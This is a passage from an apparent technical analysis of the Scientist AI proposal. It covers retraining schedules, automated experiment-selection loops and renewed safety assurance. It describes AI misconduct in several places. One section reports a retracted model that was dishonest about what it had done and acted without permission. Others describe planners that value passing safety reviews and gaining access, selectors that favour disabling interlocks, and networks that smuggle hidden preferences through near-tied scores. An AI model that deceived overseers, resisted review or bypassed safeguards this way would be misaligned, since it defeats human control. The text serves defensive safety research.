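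They also compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected at such a point never contradict the model. If a predictor gives a compound little chance of working, and so nobody tests it, no record will show that the predictor was wrong. A surprise trigger will not fire, and retraining will produce the same prediction. Only testing the compound despite the forecast can correct the error.

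### Selecting between versions

Choosing versions by their results in use can produce steering even when the training inside each version is harmless. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this with two deliberately simple tasks. (An auto-induced shift is a change in the data that the algorithm itself causes.)

In the first task, a learner predicts two random numbers at each step, both with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number has no variance on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes the whole variance of the first number from the error on the next step. In the second task, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. If it cooperates,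 it loses half a point now and gains one point on the next step. The algorithm counts only the current reward, so it should always defect.

Ordinary training almost always behaved as intended on both tasks. The researchers then added population-based training, keeping the same measure of performance. This method trains many learners in parallel and, after each interval, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and varies the copies' settings. Large populations trained this way often sacrificed current performance to make later steps easier. This failure was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals between selections.

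Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes the next step easier, the benefit goes to whichever learner arrives next. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level of ordinary training on both tasks, except with small populations and short intervals. With ten learners and a selection after every step, for example, agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

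Swapping did not work well in a more complicated simulation of news recommendation. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate, and users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Selection produced extra shift only among learners with accuracy above 60 per cent, which suggests that weaker learners could not exploit it. The simulation is a toy, but swapping would also be hard to apply to science because it assumes that the copies of the environment don't influence one another, and scientists in different laboratories read the same journals.

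### The rule on later observations

Bengio and colleagues (2026) allow the consequences of released answers to enter a later training run as ordinary records, but not to be used to select a Predictor. The developer must therefore choose among a run's saved checkpoints by measures that depend only on that run's fixed dataset. The formal model excludes any causal model in which the answers of a Predictor trained on Dₙ influence a record in Dₙ, though answers from earlier versions may have influenced those records.

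In the reagent example, the dataset for the second version would record that the first version released a forecast of 0 and that orders averaged 10. The next batch would record a forecast of 10 and orders of 15. Training rewards the new version for explaining these numbers but doesn't reward the old version for having caused them. The records can also make retraining converge faster, because a Predictor that learns the response "10 plus half the forecast" lets the scaffold solve for 20 directly instead of approaching it over many rounds. The drawback is that the system learns about its own situation from these records.

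A developer can follow the rule within each run and still defeat its purpose between runs. Suppose a team deploys two network designs for a year, finds that one made better forecasts in use, and builds the next version on that design. The objective of the next run contains no forbidden signal, but the team has done by hand what the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments. Teams should therefore compare designs on fixed data or sealed forecasts.

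Retraining triggers can create a similar problem. If the developer retrains whenever the deployed version's accuracy drops, a version that makes self-fulfilling forecasts will stay in use longer than one whose forecasts don't influence outcomes. Retraining on a schedule fixed in advance avoids this, as does a surprise trigger that uses only measurements that released answers could not have affected.

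Steering can also persist without any selection. In the random walk, any released probability between 1/4 and 3/4 comes true, so the scaffold has to choose among many correct forecasts. If its rule is to stay close to the previous version's forecast, a drift that arose by chance in the first version will continue in the next. Auditors should therefore check that the scaffold's rules don't copy old answers forward. They should also check this when no forecast would stay correct after release, since Bengio and colleagues then let the scaffold pick the one that comes closest to being correct.

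### As the interval shrinks

The schedule formula gives a shorter interval when a retraining round costs less. If C consists of 150 for compute and 50 for assurance, a streaming update that removes nearly all the compute cost reduces the best interval from 10 months to about 5. If the developer also skips assurance, C and the interval both fall to near zero, which amounts to continuous learning. The formula leaves out the risk that each new version brings. If a round has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a version that causes $50 billion of damage, the expected loss adds 50 to C and lengthens the ten-month interval to 11.2 months.

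Developers can follow Bengio and colleagues' rule on later observations literally at any retraining interval. A run on a single record has a fixed dataset, and the consequences of an answer can wait for the next run even if it starts a second later. But shorter intervals bring those consequences into the weights sooner. Over ten years, the weights would reflect the consequences of earlier answers 12 times with retraining every ten months and 87,600 times with hourly updates. Training from scratch every hour would take far too much compute, so short intervals push developers toward updating the old weights, which can pass on a hidden goal. A model with such a goal would then get frequent information about its progress toward it.

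Small lapses in the rule also matter more when retraining is frequent. Picking the best of ten saved versions by their results in use puts at most log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits of information about consequences into the weights. That limit comes to about 4 bits a year if the choice is made every ten months, and about 1,200 if it is made daily.

Krueger and colleagues found another cause of failure, which can arise without selection between learners. In three of five runs shown, a simple algorithm that updated during play and counted only immediate rewards kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its current move usually matched its previous one, so it credited cooperation with the good conditions that its earlier cooperation had produced. A network that learns continuously from the results of its recent answers could make the same mistake. Long intervals between retrainings, with a record of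 every released answer, make it easier to separate the effects of current answers from those of earlier ones.

Long intervals can help accuracy too. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare releasing a model after every update with collecting many samples between releases. Waiting reaches the stable point faster when forecasts strongly influence the data, while frequent release works well when they have little influence.

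The retraining interval should therefore depend on cost and on how much the system's answers can affect its data. A forecast of tomorrow's temperature doesn't change the weather, so hourly updates from station readings give up little protection, provided the developer still tests the update procedure and keeps each version for auditors. Forecasts about drug candidates influence which trials laboratories run, and the results enter the next dataset. In that field, the scaffold can add new results to the query or the corpus every day while the weights stay frozen for months.

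## Letting the predictor choose the next experiments

Forecasts about drug candidates influence which trials laboratories run, even when nobody asks the predictor what to test. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues proposed asking the predictor directly. They describe research as a cycle in which data suggest several theories, an experiment helps to tell them apart, and its result joins the data. They argue that a system that only estimates probabilities can support the whole cycle, so scientific discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning.

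### The research cycle

1. The theory sampler draws theories in proportion to their posterior probability.
2. An experiment generator proposes experiments, favouring those whose results should say most about which theory is true.
3. The guardrail rejects proposals that look dangerous or unethical.
4. People run the remaining experiments, or simulate them.
5. The results join the dataset, the posterior changes, and the cycle starts again.

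The generator ranks experiments by expected information gain, which is how much an experiment is expected to reduce uncertainty over theories. For an experiment e with possible outcomes y,

EIG(e) = Σ P(T) P(y | T, e) ln [P(y | T, e) / P(y | e)], summed over T and y

Here P(T) is the current probability of theory T, and P(y | e) is the forecast averaged over all the theories. The result equals the average drop in the posterior's entropy, −Σ P(T) ln P(T), which measures how evenly belief is spread across the theories.

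Take the chemist's theories A and B (80 and 40 per cent positive assays) at even odds, with an entropy of 0.693 nats. A positive result from her usual assay lifts A to 0.67 and leaves an entropy of 0.637. A negative result lowers A to 0.25 and leaves 0.562. Positives have a probability of 0.6, so the average is 0.607 and the expected gain is 0.086 nats. (This matches the most that knowing the theory could add to one forecast, because an assay says as much about the theory as the theory says about the assay.)

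Another experiment succeeds 90 per cent of the time under theory A and 10 per cent under theory B. It yields 0.368 nats of information on average, more than half of the 0.693 needed to settle which theory is right. Six of the usual assays together yield only 0.362, because each partly repeats what the others have shown. An experiment is informative only if the theories give its outcomes different probabilities. A coin toss is completely unpredictable, but it yields no information because both theories give heads the same probability.

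Nobody can list every possible experiment, so Bengio and colleagues would train the generator as a generative flow network, which samples experiments with a probability that rises with their information gain. If the probability is proportional to the gain, the generator proposes the better of the chemist's two experiments 81 per cent of the time. To avoid averaging over many theories and outcomes for each candidate, they would first train a second network to estimate the gain from simulated examples:

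- An exploratory version of the generator draws an experiment.
- The sampler draws a theory relevant to it.
- The inference network draws an outcome, assuming that the theory is true and someone has run the experiment.

The training target is the logarithm in the formula. For the usual assay, it is 0.288 if the draw is A and the result is positive, −0.693 for A and a negative, −0.405 for B and a positive, and 0.405 for B and a negative. The average, weighted by how often each case occurs, is 0.086. The 2026 design has no sampler of whole theories, but the scaffold could get the same ratio from the Predictor's probabilities for an outcome with and without a hypothesis in the context.

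The score covers only the theories under consideration. If neither A nor B involves heat, an assay on a heated sample scores the same 0.086 as one at room temperature. If heating costs anything extra, a rule that weighs gain against cost will never choose the heated assay, and nobody will find out that the compound breaks down when heated.

### How the loop becomes an agent

Suppose a laboratory automates the whole cycle, with a robot running the experiments. This is a closed loop, because the system's outputs determine which experiments the robot runs, and the results feed into the system's later outputs. The network still has frozen weights and no memory, but the system as a whole has every part of an agent.

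| Part of an agent | Where it sits in the loop |
|---|---|
| Memory | The dataset, or the block of new results in the query |
| Belief | The posterior over theories |
| Goal | The instruction to reduce uncertainty |
| Policy | The rule that picks an experiment from the scores |
| Action | The experiment that the robot runs |

If the 90/10 experiment succeeds, the probability of A rises to 0.9, and repeating the experiment would yield only 0.146 nats on average. The rule then switches to another question if one offers more. The loop can do this even though the network keeps no memory between experiments because, like the thermostat, it gets a fresh reading of its progress each time.

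This kind of agency is at least visible, because people wrote the goal as a line of code, but the wording of that line matters a great deal. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that maximizes the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do so by making the world more predictable. A loop that seeks to reduce uncertainty can have the same fault. For example, if there is an even chance that a reagent will run short in March, buying the whole stock makes a shortage certain. This removes 0.693 nats of uncertainty, but nobody learns anything from it.

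The formula above scores that purchase zero because the outcome was certain once the purchase went ahead, so observing it would give no information. The formula and the fall in entropy agree only when the experiment can't change what is being studied. A developer should therefore use the formula, and apply it to lasting mechanisms, such as whether a compound blocks an enzyme, rather than to future events that the laboratory could bring about.

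### Planning several experiments ahead

The rule so far picks the experiment with the highest expected gain now, without considering what it makes possible later. Suppose the chemist has four weeks and can do one thing a week. If she runs the usual assay every week, her total expected gain is 0.274 nats. If she spends the first week building a heated chamber and then runs the 90/10 experiment three times, the total is 0.598 nats, but a one-step rule never chooses this plan because building the chamber tells her nothing by itself.

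*Deep Adaptive Design* (Foster, Ivanova and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to plan a whole sequence of experiments. In each round of training, a simulator draws a theory, and the network chooses an experiment, receives a simulated outcome and chooses again until the sequence ends. The training score compares how well the true theory explains the full history with how well a set of randomly drawn theories does. Foster and colleagues prove that the information from a sequence equals the sum of the expected gains at each step, so the network can learn from the total without computing a posterior along the way. After training, the network's weights stay frozen, and it takes the history of experiments as input.

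In one of their examples, someone has two measurements to find a signal source on a line, starting from a bell-shaped prior centred on zero. The best single measurement is at zero, but a reading there shows how far away the source is and not which side it is on, so the side for the second measurement must be guessed. The trained network measures first at about −0.4, giving up some information to make the second measurement more useful.

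The table gives the information gained in three simulated tasks, in nats. The figures for the first two tasks are lower bounds.

| Task | Random choice | Fixed set written by people | Fixed set chosen by optimization | One-step adaptive choice | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate two hidden sources with 30 measurements | 8.30 | – | 8.84 | 8.78 | 10.93 |
| Learn how a person discounts delayed rewards with 20 questions | – | 1.86 | 2.52 | 4.45 | 5.02 |
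| Estimate an infection rate with 4 observations | – | – | 2.02 | 2.08 | 2.11 |

Adapting to earlier answers made a large difference on the questions about delayed rewards but hardly any on the infection rate. The gain from looking ahead is harder to isolate. One-step choice should have helped in locating sources, but it did no better than a fixed plan. Foster and colleagues suggest that one-step methods suffer both from failing to plan and from approximating the posterior poorly at each step, a problem the trained network avoids. On the infection rate, the difference between one-step choice and the network is about one standard error. The simulator that trained the network also produced the test outcomes, so the results don't show how well the network would perform if the true theory were one it hadn't been trained on.

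The network was also faster, making all 30 measurement choices in 0.05 seconds, while the one-step method took about two and a half hours. The difference matters for a survey in which a person is waiting, but much less for an assay that takes a week.

Planning ahead also gives value to actions that yield no information themselves. Suppose a safety review after the first week has an even chance of stopping the chemist's project. The expected information from the chamber plan then falls from 0.598 nats to 0.299. A planner would therefore value making sure the project passes the review at 0.299 nats, more than three of the usual assays yield. Money, access to instruments and permission to continue become valuable for the same reason, though nobody listed them as goals. A one-step rule gives them all a value of zero because none of them yields information immediately.

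Training also rewards the network for the consequences of its choices, though only in simulation. For experiments with discrete outcomes, Foster and colleagues use a gradient estimator from reinforcement learning. Consequence-invariant training rules out such rewards for the Predictor, so the planner would have to be a separate network. *Amortized Bayesian Experimental Design with In-Context Knowledge Conditioning* (2026) cites successors, including ALINE and JADAI, that train inference and the choice of data jointly. In a Scientist AI, joint training would reward the Predictor for consequences, which its training is supposed to avoid.

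Foster and colleagues prove that the best next experiment doesn't depend on the order in which the earlier results arrived. This is useful for safety because the scaffold can shuffle the records before each choice, so that a network can't use their order to store a message. Shuffling loses no information if the records are complete. The theorem assumes that each outcome depends only on the theory and the experiment, which is false if, say, the sample degrades between tests.

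### Loops in real laboratories

Robots have run cycles like this since at least 2004, when Ross King's group described one that formed hypotheses about the function of yeast genes, chose growth experiments to test them and carried them out. Its method of choosing experiments was competitive with people's. It cost about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random. The robot worked on a single well-understood pathway, using a logical model the researchers had built for it, so it had only a few explicit hypotheses to consider.

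A loop can go wrong after it has chosen its experiments, when it interprets the results. In 2023 the team behind A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 new inorganic compounds in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that none of the compounds was new. If a loop had recorded "new compound" as an observation, it would have planned its next experiments on that basis. Under the 2026 design's contextualization, the X-ray pattern would count as a fact, and the compound's identity would remain a hypothesis with a probability attached.

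*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews recent systems called AI scientists. Laboratories have confirmed several of these systems' findings, but the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". The review contrasts biology with mathematics, where a program can check each candidate solution with very little compute and so can test huge numbers of them. In biology, each test is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. This makes the choice of experiment more important, but it also means that few loops have run long enough to measure how much good choices help.

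Fang and colleagues envision scientists choosing which experiments to pursue while the AI keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis behind it. This resembles the division of labour in the Scientist AI proposal, except that the record is a memory of what happened to the system's suggestions. Fang and colleagues also want the methods to learn from experimental feedback. For a Scientist AI, this is safe only if results enter training as observations to explain. If training rewarded hypotheses that led to successes, it would select for consequences.

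### Whether a passive predictor must fall behind

The online post *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI* argues that seeking information agentically is usually the best way to do science, so Bengio's team "will always be behind labs that allow their AI" to explore. Its theoretical argument is that nobody can work out the correct causal model from correlations without causal assumptions or actions.

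Suppose the level of a protein is high in half of all cell samples, and 90 per cent of those samples are dying, compared with 10 per cent of the rest. Under theory C, the protein kills cells. Under theory D, dying cells make the protein. Both theories can predict exactly these frequencies, so even a million observations yield zero nats of information about which is right. If someone raises the protein level artificially, C predicts that 90 per cent of the samples will die and D predicts the usual 50 per cent. Starting from even odds, observing one sample treated this way yields 0.102 nats on average.

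A commenter replies that some causal assumptions are easy to come by, since causes generally precede effects and people usually use causal language correctly. The post's author answers that a system that relies on such assumptions would be indexing human knowledge rather than doing science. Both have a point. Measuring the same cells every hour could separate C from D by timing, but it wouldn't rule out a third factor that raises the protein first and kills the cells later.

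The objection is weaker against the actual proposal, because the predictor's dataset would include medical studies and other experiments in which people intervened, and the research cycle adds more. The 2026 accuracy argument also depends on data collection eventually revealing everything about the causal structure that observable facts can reveal. If nobody runs the experiment that distinguishes C from D, a good predictor will keep giving even odds, which is correct given the evidence but doesn't help anyone cure a disease. So someone has to run the experiments, and the question is whether the network has to choose them.

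Bengio and colleagues (2026) answer the objection by separating the component that acts from the one that must stay honest. People or explicit, audited scaffold code can decide what to search for and test, while the Predictor supplies probabilities. *AI Safety* (2026) describes the same arrangement, in which the scaffold receives the goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, such as installing a software patch.

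Foster and colleagues' results offer some support for using readable code to choose experiments. On simulated questions about delayed rewards, an ordinary algorithm that updated a posterior and picked a question at each step gained 4.45 nats of information, 89 per cent of what the trained planner gained. In the task with two hidden sources, however, a method built the same way did no better than a fixed plan, so a developer can't assume that a simple selector will perform as well as a trained one.

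### What an audit of the selector can miss

A rule such as "run the experiment with the highest expected gain" is easy to audit, but the gains themselves are not, because they come from a network. Suppose the 50 best candidates have expected gains within 0.002 nats of one another. A network with a hidden goal could put any of them at the top by changing its probabilities slightly, so each choice of experiment could encode up to 5.6 bits of the network's own preference. An audit would still find that the code had followed the rule.

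Honest errors in the estimates also cause trouble. If 1,000 candidates all have a true gain of 0.086 nats and the estimates are off by about 0.03 in either direction, the top one will have an estimated gain of about 0.18, because choosing the highest estimate favors overestimates. An experiment that relies on a faulty instrument can look like the best in the list if the predictor wrongly treats the instrument as accurate. The laboratory can check for this by comparing the average estimated gain with how much the new results improved sealed forecasts of other measurements.

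The guarantees behind the Predictor also don't extend to the selector. Bengio and colleagues require explicit, audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes. Their examples of acceptable criteria include calibration on the fixed dataset and estimates of harm, but not expected information gain. They leave richer scaffolds, and the safety of agentic ones, to future work. They permit tools that reduce approximation error on the current query, but a new laboratory measurement changes the posterior that the Predictor approximates, so that permission doesn't cover it.

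The choice of experiments affects that posterior over many rounds. The safety argument assumes a neutral data-collection process, and the formal model treats the selection of each record as causally exogenous, meaning that nothing in the modelled world causes it. In a closed loop, the system's earlier answers help to cause it. If the scaffold reports how it chose and leaves nothing out, the choice won't bias the posterior, but it will still affect which questions stay open. A loop that chooses experiments to learn how well compounds work may never order a toxicity test, and the next version's guardrail will then assess toxic compounds on very little evidence. A developer can prevent this by reserving part of the budget for experiments that reduce uncertainty about harm.

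### Whether tampering counts as information

In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that an AI that designs experiments might try to "tamper with the sources of information gain". Whether tampering would help it depends on how the scaffold measures information gain.

If someone rigs the chemist's assay to print "positive" every time, a predictor that correctly accounts for the rigging gives that result the same probability under A and B, so the expected information gain is zero. But if the scaffold scores experiments afterwards by how much the recorded results reduced the entropy of the posterior, tampering scores highly. Ten forged positives would raise the probability of A to 0.999 and score 0.685 of the possible 0.693 nats, even if B is true. A selector trained on realized gains would therefore learn to favor forged data. The 2025 design avoids this because it trains the generator on estimates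 from simulated outcomes, never on laboratory results.

Expected gain still rewards tampering that gives access to more informative data. Suppose theories A and B differ most at a temperature that a safety interlock prevents the equipment from reaching. The experiment's expected gain is 0.086 nats with the interlock on and 0.368 with it off. The extra information is real, so an honest predictor scores the experiment higher with the interlock off. The same goes for reading another laboratory's private data or running a trial on people who haven't consented.

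Bengio and colleagues propose to exclude such hacking from the scope of the experiment and to model the AI's computations as external to the hypothetical world. This should stop the system from proposing to alter its own code, since that code doesn't exist in that world. It does much less to prevent hacks that target interlocks, databases or people, which do exist there. To rule those out, someone has to define hacking, and Bengio and colleagues explain in the same paper why people fail to write rules without loopholes.

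The exclusion can also hide tampering. If the query stipulates that no experiment can affect the computer that stores the results, the predictor will ignore the possibility that a protocol overwrites them. The scaffold should therefore score the information with the exclusion in place, then separately ask the guardrail, without the exclusion, how likely the protocol is to cause harm or corrupt the records. This doesn't help if the network itself has a hidden goal, because the scores and the risk estimates come from the same weights.

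The most dependable protection is to limit what the scaffold can request. If it can order only assays from a fixed menu, with set ranges for dose and temperature, it can't request an experiment that turns off an interlock, however high that experiment scores. But the loop also can't run a new kind of experiment, such as the heated chamber, until people add it to the menu.

### Ways to loosen the loop

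A developer can keep the research cycle but make it less like an agent by weakening the link between each result and the choice of the next experiment.

Batches are the simplest method. The scaffold chooses 20 experiments at once and uses their results only after all of them have finished, so it cannot adapt within a batch. In Foster and colleagues' simulations, fixing every experiment in advance yielded half as much information on delayed rewards (2.52 nats instead of 5.02) and 4 per cent less on infection rates. Smaller batches should lose less information. The scaffold has to score the batch as a whole, because the 20 best individual experiments may be nearly identical.

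A scientist can also choose from a list of ten candidates that the scaffold shows with their scores, using knowledge about cost, ethics and feasibility that the system may lack. If the best candidate offers 0.368 nats and the other nine 0.086 each, a scientist who ignored the scores and picked at random would gain only 0.114 on average. If she always takes the top candidate, she makes the same choice as the automatic rule, only later. The network still influences which candidates are listed, so the scaffold could mix in candidates from a separate program and leave out any persuasive text.

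Randomized selection leaves each choice partly to chance, as the 2025 proposal already does by sampling. With the chemist's two experiments, sampling in proportion to gain yields 0.314 nats on average, 15 per cent less than always taking the better one. The loss grows when there are many weak candidates. With one experiment at 0.368 and twenty at 0.086, the generator picks the best only 18 per cent of the time and the average falls to 0.136. Sampling in proportion to the cube of the gain raises the average to 0.310. Choosing a small share of experiments entirely at random, without using the scores, is also one of the few ways the loop would ever heat a sample when none of its theories involves heat.

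A fixed budget pauses the loop after a set number of experiments until people review it. The pause gives up whatever the next experiments would have found, but that loss shrinks as a question nears an answer. The sixth of the usual assays adds only 0.041 nats. If people set the budget in advance and no result can increase it, a planner also gains nothing by trying to get a larger one. It could still gain by avoiding an early stop, so a budget works best with one-step choice, which looks only one experiment ahead.

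The table compares these methods with a fully automatic loop on the five protections against hidden agency.

| Protection | Automatic loop | Batches | Human choice from a list | Randomized selection | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan carries over between queries | Lost | Weakened, with one step per batch | Weakened, since a person can break the sequence | Weakened, since a plan can't count on its next step | Lost until the budget ends |
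| No record of the system's own situation | Lost, because results show which proposals went ahead | Lost, but updated less often | Weakened if records omit who proposed each experiment | Weakened, since a result may reflect chance | Lost until the budget ends |
| Copies share no state | Lost if copies read one another's results | Same, with slower exchange | Same, with a person in between | Same, with a noisier exchange | Same, for a limited time |
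| No training signal from consequences | Kept if results enter only as observations | Kept on the same condition | Kept on the same condition | Kept on the same condition | Kept on the same condition |
| Repeatable answers | Kept if the operator stores the data at each step | Kept, with fewer copies to store | Kept for the scores, but nobody can replay the person's choice | Kept if the operator also stores the random seed | Kept if the operator stores the data at each step |

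None of the four measures fully restores the first three protections, because any experiment that the system suggests and someone runs can return information about what the system did. They do reduce how often that information arrives and how reliably the system can act on it. Over 100 experiments, a fully automatic loop that runs them one at a time can react to results 99 times, while a loop that runs them in batches of 20 can react four times. If a scientist also rejects or replaces some of each batch, and a tenth of the experiments are chosen at random, any plan that spans batches would have to work despite both.

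## Renewing the safety assurance for each retrained version

Retraining adds the results of the predictor's experiments to its weights, but each round produces a network that nobody has tested. The developer then has to work out which reasons for trusting the old version still apply. Safety-critical industries set out such reasons in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) includes training and fine-tuning in the development that a safety case should cover.

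A new version can be less safe than the old one. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that the new model was more often dishonest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and that it went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

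### What carries over

If the developer retrains from scratch with the same code and a larger dataset, evidence about the training procedure mostly still applies, but evidence about the old network mostly doesn't apply to the new one.

| Evidence for the old version | Status after retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof of the safety bound | Holds, because the proof works for any fixed dataset |
| Review of the training code and objective | Holds if the code is the same, but someone must check the new run's logs |
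| Argument that training doesn't favour dangerous networks | Holds as far as it rests on the procedure |
| Argument that dangerous networks are rare at the start | Needs another look, because "dangerous" depends on the posterior |
| Check that the guardrail would be adequate with exact probabilities | Needs repeating, for the same reason |
| Tests of the contextualization program | Hold for kinds of record that the tests covered |
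| Calibration tests, harm tests and red teaming | Need repeating |
| Findings about the network's internal structure | Lost, because the new network arranges its features differently |
| Scaffold code, access limits and monitoring | Hold if nobody has changed them |

Two of these rows depend on the posterior, Pₙ, which Bengio and colleagues use to judge whether a predictor is dangerous. New data change Pₙ, so they can make a network dangerous without altering its weights. For example, a March version that recommends the compound that failed its toxicity test in May was safe by March's posterior but may be dangerous by June's. If the new version fails, the operator returns to the old one, so the old version needs the toxicity result in its queries before anyone uses it again.

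Developers also have to confirm again that releases which each pass the guardrail stay within A_safe together, because that depends on the posterior too.

Test questions can be reused for a retrained version more readily than test results, but each round of retraining needs some new accuracy questions to replace those whose answers have entered the training data.

### The bound over a sequence of versions

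The 2026 safety bound, C_bad × R_shell, covers a single training run. Bengio and colleagues don't extend it to successive versions in their discussion of what a concrete design needs or in their list of future work, but a simple bound for those versions follows.

Let p be a limit on the chance that any one run produces a dangerous predictor. If a dangerous version appears among K versions, one of them must be the earliest. The chance that version k is the earliest dangerous one is at most p, so

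Probability(at least one dangerous version) ≤ K × p

This is a union bound, so the runs don't have to be independent, but p must hold for every run whose predecessors were all safe, whatever data those predecessors led people to collect.

Monthly retraining over ten years produces 120 versions. If p is one in a billion (an invented figure), the ten-year risk is at most 1.2 in ten million. If p is one in a thousand, the limit is 12 per cent, and the true risk could be as high as 11.3 per cent if the runs are independent. To keep the ten-year risk at one in a million, each of 120 versions needs a p of one in 120 million, while each of 12 versions needs only one in 12 million.

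The risk of harm can accumulate even when every version passes as safe. A version passes if it adds no more than A_safe to the log-odds of the harm. Suppose A_safe is 0.1, every version adds the full 0.1, and the increases add up. Then 12 versions multiply the odds of the harm by 3.3, and 120 versions multiply them by about 160,000. The developer should set a limit for the whole programme and divide it among the versions. The drawback is that each version then has a lower A_safe, which Bengio and colleagues note usually enlarges the set of predictors that count as dangerous and may raise R_shell.

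Their analysis leaves out two things that matter more in a sequence of retrained versions. The first is data chosen to steer the posterior. Bengio and colleagues think such steering would be difficult to do and very unlikely to happen by accident. But a company that wants its compound to look safe can watch how each version responds to the true results the company submits, then choose more effective ones for the next round. The second is the interaction of several predictors. Successive versions interact if some laboratories keep the old one while others move to the new, because each version's answers affect the experiments that the other later learns from.

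A sequence of versions also provides some evidence about p, the chance of a bad version, but very little. Each retired version trained from scratch is an independent run, and testers can attack it without time pressure to see whether it was dangerous. If twelve versions in a row turn out safe, the 95 per cent upper limit on p is still 22 per cent, because a process that fails 22 per cent of the time produces twelve good versions in a row about one time in twenty. A good track record can't support a figure such as one in a billion, so the assurance depends almost entirely on the argument about the procedure.

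### Small training changes with broad effects

According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an aligned language model on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers named emergent misalignment. It gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on 48 preregistered questions. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the broad misalignment disappeared.

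Fine-tuning on material other than code can also make a model less safe. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Adding a vector associated with honesty to the network's internal activations then raised the honesty score to 79.4 per cent, but 24.2 per cent of answers were still misaligned. A developer who tested only honesty would have concluded that the repaired model was better than the original.

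A single misalignment rate can also hide a change in behaviour. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) shows that fine-tuned models can have the same overall rate but misbehave in different ways. Its benchmark, EMERGE, compares each fine-tuned model with its base across eight behaviours. It uses matched harmless training as a control, so that testers don't blame the training data for changes that any fine-tuning would cause.

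Testers may get no warning from the training loss either. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower loss. However, the model's activations on a test question before fine-tuning could partly predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Testers might use this to decide where to test most thoroughly.

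Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a trait can pass between models through data that never mention it. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a teacher model with a prompt such as "You are obsessed with cats" continues number sequences, and a student model is fine-tuned only on those numbers. The student sometimes picks up the obsession, to the point of answering in cat puns. In one of Cloud and colleagues' experiments, the share of replies naming the owl as a favourite animal rose from 12 per cent to more than 60. The effect was reliable in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B. It occurred only when the teacher and student started from the same or closely matched weights.

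The 2026 paper's title attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation. If that is right, full retraining is safer than adding small sets of weights, which developers may prefer to do between rounds. The paper studies open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so the explanation may not apply to the GPT results.

### Whether a posterior-trained predictor would behave this way

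In these experiments, researchers took chat models that had learned to imitate human text and fine-tuned them on narrow data alone. The Predictor would not start from a pretrained language model, and a full round includes all the old data, so six thousand bad examples would be mixed with everything that contradicts them.

How reassuring this is depends on why emergent misalignment happens. The persona paper gives two accounts. In the inference account, the model treats narrow, competently bad data as evidence about the kind of author who would write it, and what it infers about that author affects every answer. In the by-product account, training pushes the weights in directions that help with the narrow task and happen to affect other behaviour too.

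In the paper's experiment, activation directions already present before fine-tuning carried the misalignment. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding them to a model that had not been fine-tuned raised it as high as 45.4 per cent. Removing them from the weight updates made almost no difference (26.6 per cent). This counts somewhat in favour of the inference account.

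If the inference account is correct, contextualization should help. The Predictor would record the insecure code as something a particular source wrote and revise its beliefs about that source. It doesn't answer in an author's voice, so unfavorable beliefs about an author shouldn't lead to bad advice. Its beliefs should still change broadly. If replications contradict 40 of a laboratory's toxicity results, the posterior should give less weight to the laboratory's other 900, and risk estimates will change even for compounds with no new records. Some broad changes are therefore correct, and a test that treats every one as a fault would reject good versions.

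If the by-product account is correct, it applies to any neural network, including the Predictor. The risk would be greatest when the developer trains old weights on new data alone, and smallest in a full round.

Something like subliminal learning could occur in the 2025 design, because the theory sampler and the inference network train partly on each other's outputs. The old version's outputs can then shape the new version's training data. Training each round from new random weights would remove the shared starting point that the effect seems to need.

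The experiments apply almost directly to the guardrail that LawZero plans to build in the near term, because it would be a fine-tuned version of an existing frontier model. For the full design, they are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting what will go wrong. A developer could learn more by training a small Predictor twice, once with a batch of insecure code or careless assays and once without it, and comparing the two versions' answers on unrelated subjects.

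### Checking a new version

1. Review the new data before training. Reviewers check where each batch came from, how the source chose it, and whether any record contains text or scores that an earlier version produced. They also examine a random sample for errors in contextualization. If none of 3,000 records is mislabelled, the error rate is probably below 0.1 per cent, which in a batch of ten million still allows up to 10,000 mistakes.
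2. Audit the training run. The auditor confirms that the code matches the reviewed copy, that the weights started from new random values, and that the choice among saved checkpoints used only the fixed dataset.
3. Test calibration on results held back from training. Among 1,000 forecasts of 0.8, about 800 should come true, with a standard deviation of about 13. If only 760 do, the version is overconfident.
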